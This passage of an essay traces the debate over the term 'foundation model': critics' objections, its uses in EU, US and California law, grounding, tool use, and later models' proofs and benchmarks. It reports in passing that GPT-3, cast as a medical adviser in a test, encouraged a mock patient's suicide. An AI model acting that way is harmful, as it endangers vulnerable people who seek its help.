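Bender also worried that exaggerated claims for the models would, as she tweeted, "suck the oxygen out of the room for all other kinds of research", a line that Marcus and Davis endorsed. In September 2021 she said that neighbouring disciplines were "just starved for funding" and that she would like them to get money before "we throw money into the cloud". She was referring to the publicly funded computing that Stanford was promoting.

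Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a former president of the main American AI society, was more suspicious of the motive. He had "huge respect" for the Stanford researchers and believed their concern about the models was genuine. But he said that giving the models "a fancy name" and creating a center did "smack of flag planting", which could help raise funds.

Dietterich was milder about the name a few weeks later. In a discussion published by AIhub (2021), he repeated his quip that if these models were our foundations, they were "foundations of sand", then added that the report gave "a pretty good rationale" for the term.

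Bommasani and Liang answered Bender's point more directly than Dietterich's. They wrote that everyone at the center also did research unconnected with foundation models, or even opposed to them, and that attention to one subject need not displace others. They gave the example of causal networks and probabilistic programs, which impose a structure on a problem and then have to search slowly for an answer. A foundation model could speed up the search by proposing quick guesses.

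It is a sensible research idea, but it preserves the older methods by combining them with a foundation model, and Bender was worried about work that has no use for one. A single center could not do much to protect that work, even with good intentions, because funders and students decide for themselves what to support and study. Bender reports that AI companies took 64% of the money invested in American startups in the first half of 2025. This is evidence of where investors put their money, but only indirect evidence of what happened to research grants in linguistics.

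The October post does not address the suspicion that the name was meant to help raise money. Stanford's call for public computing power makes that suspicion reasonable, but a name can help raise money and still be accurate.

Mitchell did speak at the workshop, and the title of her keynote, listed in Stanford CRFM's programme as "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", turned the metaphor into a criticism. She questioned who had been included in the work and what should count as the foundation. Bommasani and Liang granted much of this in October. They wrote that the development of these models generally failed to center people and was closed to all but a few well-funded organizations, and that diversity was necessary but not sufficient to change this. That was a frank concession, but the name fits poorly with it because it puts the model at the base of everything.

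### Bender's later case against "AI"

Bender has since extended her complaint about naming to the whole field. In 2025 she published *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and her 2026 encyclopedia article cites the book in describing AI as a parlor trick. She traces the term "artificial intelligence" to John McCarthy's grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. She argues that it was "a marketing term" from the start, because McCarthy and his co-applicants needed a name that would cover several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. Dietterich had suspected much the same of "foundation model".

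She mainly argues that the label lumps together systems that fold proteins, play chess and produce text. Chatbots impress people because readers instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent language, and sellers can then use that impression to promote products that have nothing to do with language. She proposes naming the particular technology being discussed.

Bender is writing about "AI", but her argument is also relevant to Stanford's term. Bommasani and Liang wanted a new term because it could cover language, images and proteins at once, and she objects to that breadth. Her objection fits "AI" better, though. She writes that the systems called "AI" are separate and purpose-built, whereas GPT-3 was one model that could translate, summarize and answer questions. "Foundation model" identifies a real property of such systems, but it doesn't indicate whether a protein model is as reliable as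 a text model. Someone who relied on the label for that would be making the mistake Bender describes.

The article and the book also develop Mitchell's point about people. "AI is always people," Bender and Hanna write. The article cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort behind a machine-learning product is work on data, much of it badly paid. As for "Don't", she quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in 1976 that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom.

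### The name in law

Lawmakers adopted the term within two years. In June 2023 the European Parliament used it in its negotiating position on the AI Act. The position defined a foundation model, mostly in Stanford's terms, as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example. It therefore depends mainly on what a model can do, and the wording doesn't presuppose that anyone should build on the model. Riedl might have preferred this term, but he and the other critics probably didn't cause the change, since the member states' 2022 draft already used "general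 purpose AI".

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the category of "dual-use foundation model". The order added two requirements to Stanford's criteria. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, and it had to perform at a high level, or be easily made to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten security, such as designing biological weapons. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

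California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, defines "foundation model" in almost the same words that European negotiators had dropped. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act's main duties, such as publishing information about a new model before releasing it, apply to companies that train frontier models.

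Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a three-hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. BERT and GPT-3, the two models that prompted the name, are both foundation models under California law, but neither is close to that threshold. Stanford's definition had no minimum size, so legislators who wanted to regulate only the most powerful models had to add one.

The three terms now have different uses. "Frontier model" refers to the most capable current systems, so a model can lose the label without changing. "LLM" is the usual word for the technology behind chatbots, including in Bender's own writing. "Foundation model" is most useful to people who study how one company's model ends up inside another company's product, some of whom are severe critics. In *Fragile Foundations*, a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung on the hidden risks of generative AI, Washington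 (2025) argues that foundation models should be scrutinized because of poor data and harmful business models. At least in that report, the name made the criticism sharper, as Bommasani and Liang had hoped.

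## Were the models "castles in the air"?

Jitendra Malik, who studies computer vision at Berkeley, told the workshop that the term "foundation" was "horribly wrong". He doubted that a model trained on text could support the rest of AI. "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever," he said, in a remark Marcus and Davis quoted in their commentary.

### Language without a body

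Malik began his argument with evolution. Animals could see, move and handle things long before any could speak, and he thought human language rested on those older abilities. A child learns "heavy" partly by trying to lift things, whereas a text model learns which words tend to appear near "heavy". The model lacks grounding, which is a connection between its words and perception, action or the physical world.

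Malik's *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021) is milder than the "castles in the air" remark. His own group had pioneered a version of the method in 2014, when it trained a network on a large set of labelled photographs and then fine-tuned it to find objects in pictures. He called language models "quite useful castles" and liked the idea of adapting one big generic model to many tasks. He rejected the claim that they were a template for all AI research, but allowed that the Stanford authors might not have meant to claim so much. He thought AI did not have to copy a baby's development, but he expected broad intelligence to need perception, action, commonsense physics and a sense of other people's minds. He thought researchers who neglected many of these would probably fail.

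Bommasani and Liang repeated this list in their reply and agreed with it. They pointed out that some foundation models already had a degree of grounding. OpenAI's CLIP had learned from images paired with captions, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a language model to a second network that predicts what happens to physical objects. These examples answer the complaint about perception better than the one about action, because CLIP only processes pictures that somebody else has taken. Its perception was also fragile. CLIP was the model in Marcus and Davis's example that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on the apple.

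Liang gave a longer answer in April 2022, in a talk titled "Are Foundation Models Castles in the Air?" at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. According to the workshop's report, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), he granted that people learn from several senses at once, see the results of their own actions and produce new data by acting. He wanted to find out how much a model loses without these.

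He suspected that it loses less than people assume. Blind children learn to use colour words surprisingly well, because language contains so many clues about what colour things are. Liang also described models that learned to predict sequences of images, such as the steps in making a peanut butter sandwich. Labelling the action in each step mostly shortened the training and did little for the final performance. The second example is the better evidence, because blind children can still touch, hear and talk to people, which is very different from having no senses at all.

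The audience in Santa Fe wanted to know what Liang would count as scaling up. He was willing to add images, change the network's design or put the model inside a robot. According to the workshop report, if progress required changes like these, the people who insisted on grounding would have been right.

Developers did make those changes. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a language model that also handled images and trained it to generate a robot's actions directly. This roughly reverses the order of a baby's development, since the model learned language first and movement last.

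*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test from October 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released the month before, steered a two-armed robot by sight. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra had to choose among ready-made movements using written descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. The gap fits Malik's argument, though the ready-made movements may have hampered the model as much as the lack of vision did. The experiment comes from Toloka, a company that sells training data, and each attempt cost about $5.

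Malik was right that text would not be enough for a robot. His claim that language has to rest on perception and action has aged less well, because engineers started with language and added perception and action afterwards. He still had reason to think those two would be harder. In a 2023 podcast interview summarized in Pansari's *Grounding Language Models in the Physical World*, he discussed Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A panel at the Stanford Robotics Center, *From Foundation Models to Working Robots*, was still asking what it would take to turn impressive demonstrations into reliable use in homes and hospitals.

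### What more data cannot settle

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning, had a more mathematical objection. In a tweet that Marcus and Davis quote, he asked what scientific principle would let foundation models "circumvent the theoretical limitations of data-centric methods".

An example shows the kind of limitation he has spent much of his career on. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records took a certain drug, and 80% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. Perhaps the drug works, and 80% of all patients would recover if everyone took it. Or perhaps it does nothing, and doctors gave it only to patients with mild illness, 80% of whom would have recovered anyway. Then giving it to everyone would leave the overall recovery rate at 60%. If the records omit how ill each patient was, they would be identical in both cases, and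 even a billion more records would not show which explanation is right. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | drug) is 0.8 in both cases, but P(recovery | do(drug)), the probability of recovery when someone intervenes and gives the drug, is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

Text is a richer source than such records because it includes reports of experiments. A model that has read about a randomized trial of the drug can repeat the right answer, but somebody had to run the trial. Some participants in Santa Fe argued that a learner has to test its ideas about causes by intervening in the world. Linda Smith, a psychologist whose work Malik had quoted, thought that a system trained on recordings of what infants see and hear might learn a good deal, but doubted that it would acquire an infant's general ability to learn.

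Models can now carry out some interventions. A model that writes software can change one line, run the program and see whether the fault disappears. This doesn't circumvent Pearl's limitation, because the model is getting a different kind of data, as Pearl recommends. Models can do this only where experiments are cheap and safe, which rules out testing drugs.

### The juice test

Marcus and Davis compared AI with ordinary software. A programmer can write a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files with essentially perfect reliability. They thought a foundation for AI should be similarly dependable at absorbing new information, reasoning from it and interpreting what people say.

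They listed seven requirements. A system should keep track of the current situation and its history, and store facts in a form it can reuse. If it knows that most people in Warsaw speak Polish, it should infer that Lech from Warsaw probably does. It should reason about how things relate to one another, and work out the meaning of a phrase from its parts. It also needs common sense about time, space and causes, the ability to reason about what it knows, and some way to represent human values. They argued that foundation models were an attempt to skip all of this.

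Their best-known evidence was a story they had GPT-3 complete. In the story, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you "drink it. You are now dead," GPT-3 continued.

Grape juice is harmless, and Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what juice, drinking or death was. One completion is not enough evidence for that. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text plausibly, and a story that dwells on a strange liquid and a blocked nose does read like the start of a poisoning. A person who knew that grape juice is safe might write the same ending as a joke. Such an ending would still be a problem for anyone who had asked GPT-3 for advice. In another test Marcus and Davis cited, GPT-3 played a medical adviser and encouraged a mock patient's suicide.

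The linguist Allyson Ettinger had a clearer example. BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird", and gave the same answer for "A robin is not a", where no story would make it sensible.

### Rupees, poker and prime numbers

Marcus and Davis also made claims that could be tested on later models. They wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had "no natural way to interface with databases". Their example was the question "How much is 1256 Indian rupees in Danish Krone?" Apple's assistant Siri could answer by looking up the exchange rate and multiplying, but a foundation model could not.

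This was fair in 2021, and even the following year Chris Potts told Liang on the CS224U Podcast that GPT-3 clearly lacked an understanding of addition. It is no longer true of models with tools. The model writes a request for the exchange rate in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, say 0.075 kroner to the rupee. The model then writes a line of code to multiply the two numbers, a computer runs it, and the model gives the answer, 94.2 kroner. Text turned out to be a natural way to query a database, since programmers already wrote their queries as text. But the method is still Siri's, since the model works out what to request, while a database supplies the rate and a processor does the multiplication.

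In their boldest claim, Marcus and Davis wrote that they saw no reason to think foundation models "on their own" could match the successes of specialized systems, even in principle. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AlphaGo had won at Go, and Libratus had won at poker, each with machinery designed for its task.

In November 2026, a general model helped do something no specialized system had done. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That was probably more than all the Lean code humans had ever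 written, according to Williams.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They first used two independent tools to check that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several separate checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so no one had added an extra assumption.

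In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and the result also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

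He is right that "on their own" doesn't describe this proof, and that the proof doesn't show how well a language model would play poker. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers letters. The specialized parts here were the library and the checker, and neither can discover a proof. Marcus and Davis had expected the great successes to keep coming from systems designed for one narrow domain, but this discovery came from a mathematician and a general model.

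### What developers added

Claude and Astra differ from GPT-3 in more than size. According to Lee, OpenAI needed about two years to turn the raw model into a helpful chatbot. Developers then took a couple more years to add long reasoning, tool use and ways of managing the text that a long task generates.

Much of this relied on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In Santa Fe, Potts had asked what a model could learn from records of chess games without being given the rules or the results. He thought it could learn a great deal but might need some minimal reward. The workshop report explains why. A likely chess move isn't necessarily a good one, and reinforcement learning trains a model to choose good moves.

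This fits the idea that a foundation is unfinished. The extra training changes the same parameters that pretraining produced, and without pretraining the early attempts would be too poor to learn from. If anything, the network needed less outside help than its defenders had expected. Bommasani and Liang had compared a foundation model's quick guesses to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and looked to other methods for System 2, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. Developers got much of that reasoning by training the same network to write out long chains of steps before answering.

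Tools and proof checkers are better evidence for the critics. People designed them by hand, they work with exact symbols and rules, and they do things the network can't be trusted to do. Liang told Potts in 2022 that foundation models would "never be correct by construction", because their behaviour emerges from training. Lean gets around this by checking the result afterwards. Anyone who believes the Riemann proof is trusting Lean, however often Claude went wrong along the way. Using a dependable checker to inspect an undependable model's work is almost the opposite of the operating system Marcus and Davis had in mind, where the dependable layer lies at the bottom.

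Marcus claimed a more direct vindication in September 2026. The ARC Prize team had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which players must discover the rules. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different adapter, the software that connects a model to the test. It kept compact symbolic notes on the state of each game and on what the controls did, much like the first of the seven requirements. Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models.

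Perhaps it is, but Marcus also complained that little was known about how Astra works. He was right that somebody would have to supply the missing component if OpenAI's engineers designed the note-taking. But the note-taking may have arisen in training, which would make it another case of emergence and would also support Liang's side.

### Reliability and understanding

In his *Hot take*, Marcus said the key question was how robust Astra's ability was. Tests can answer that kind of question. Someone could write a thousand versions of the juice story, with different drinks and ailments, and count how often a model wrongly says the drinker dies. The versions would have to be new, because the original has been online for years and later models may well have trained on it. But good tests are hard to write. In September 2026, Stanford HAI reported new research that found AI benchmarks often fail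 to measure what they are supposed to.

Marcus still thinks the models are unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, he cited studies showing that companies get little return on their spending on AI. This is indirect evidence, since a reliable tool can also bring little return if it is too expensive or badly used. His narrower prediction, that the models would do best where a program can check the answer, has held up well. Such checks make it easy to score answers for reinforcement learning, and they catch mistakes before anyone relies on them. Williams, who is less sceptical, also thought models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

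Ernest Davis told Tech Monitor that BERT and GPT-3 did not show "what constitutes a real 'understanding' of language". Whether any test could show understanding depends on what the word means, and the 2021 Stanford report's section on the philosophy of understanding set out three accounts. On the first, a system understands a sentence if it forms the right internal representation of it. On the second, it has to know what would make the sentence true, which requires some link between words and things. On the third, it only has to use language in the right way. The section concluded that it was premature to rule out understanding in future models.

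On the third account, a model that passed all thousand versions of the juice story would understand juice about as well as most people do. Applying the first account would require looking inside the network, which researchers have begun to do. Potts told the Santa Fe workshop that in several important cases, activity inside models such as BERT mirrored the causal structure of what the models were processing. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) cites evidence that language models form internal representations of space and time, and argues that a mind needs a connection to the world but not a body.

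The philosopher Lisa Miracchi was not persuaded by Potts's method because she doubted that anyone could interpret a network's internal activity without considering how the network interacts with its surroundings. Potts asked what would be missing from a model that had rich data from several senses. Miracchi replied that human perception is a continuous loop of sensing and acting, which cannot be divided neatly into inputs and outputs. If she is right, even a perfect score on the juice test would not settle the question.
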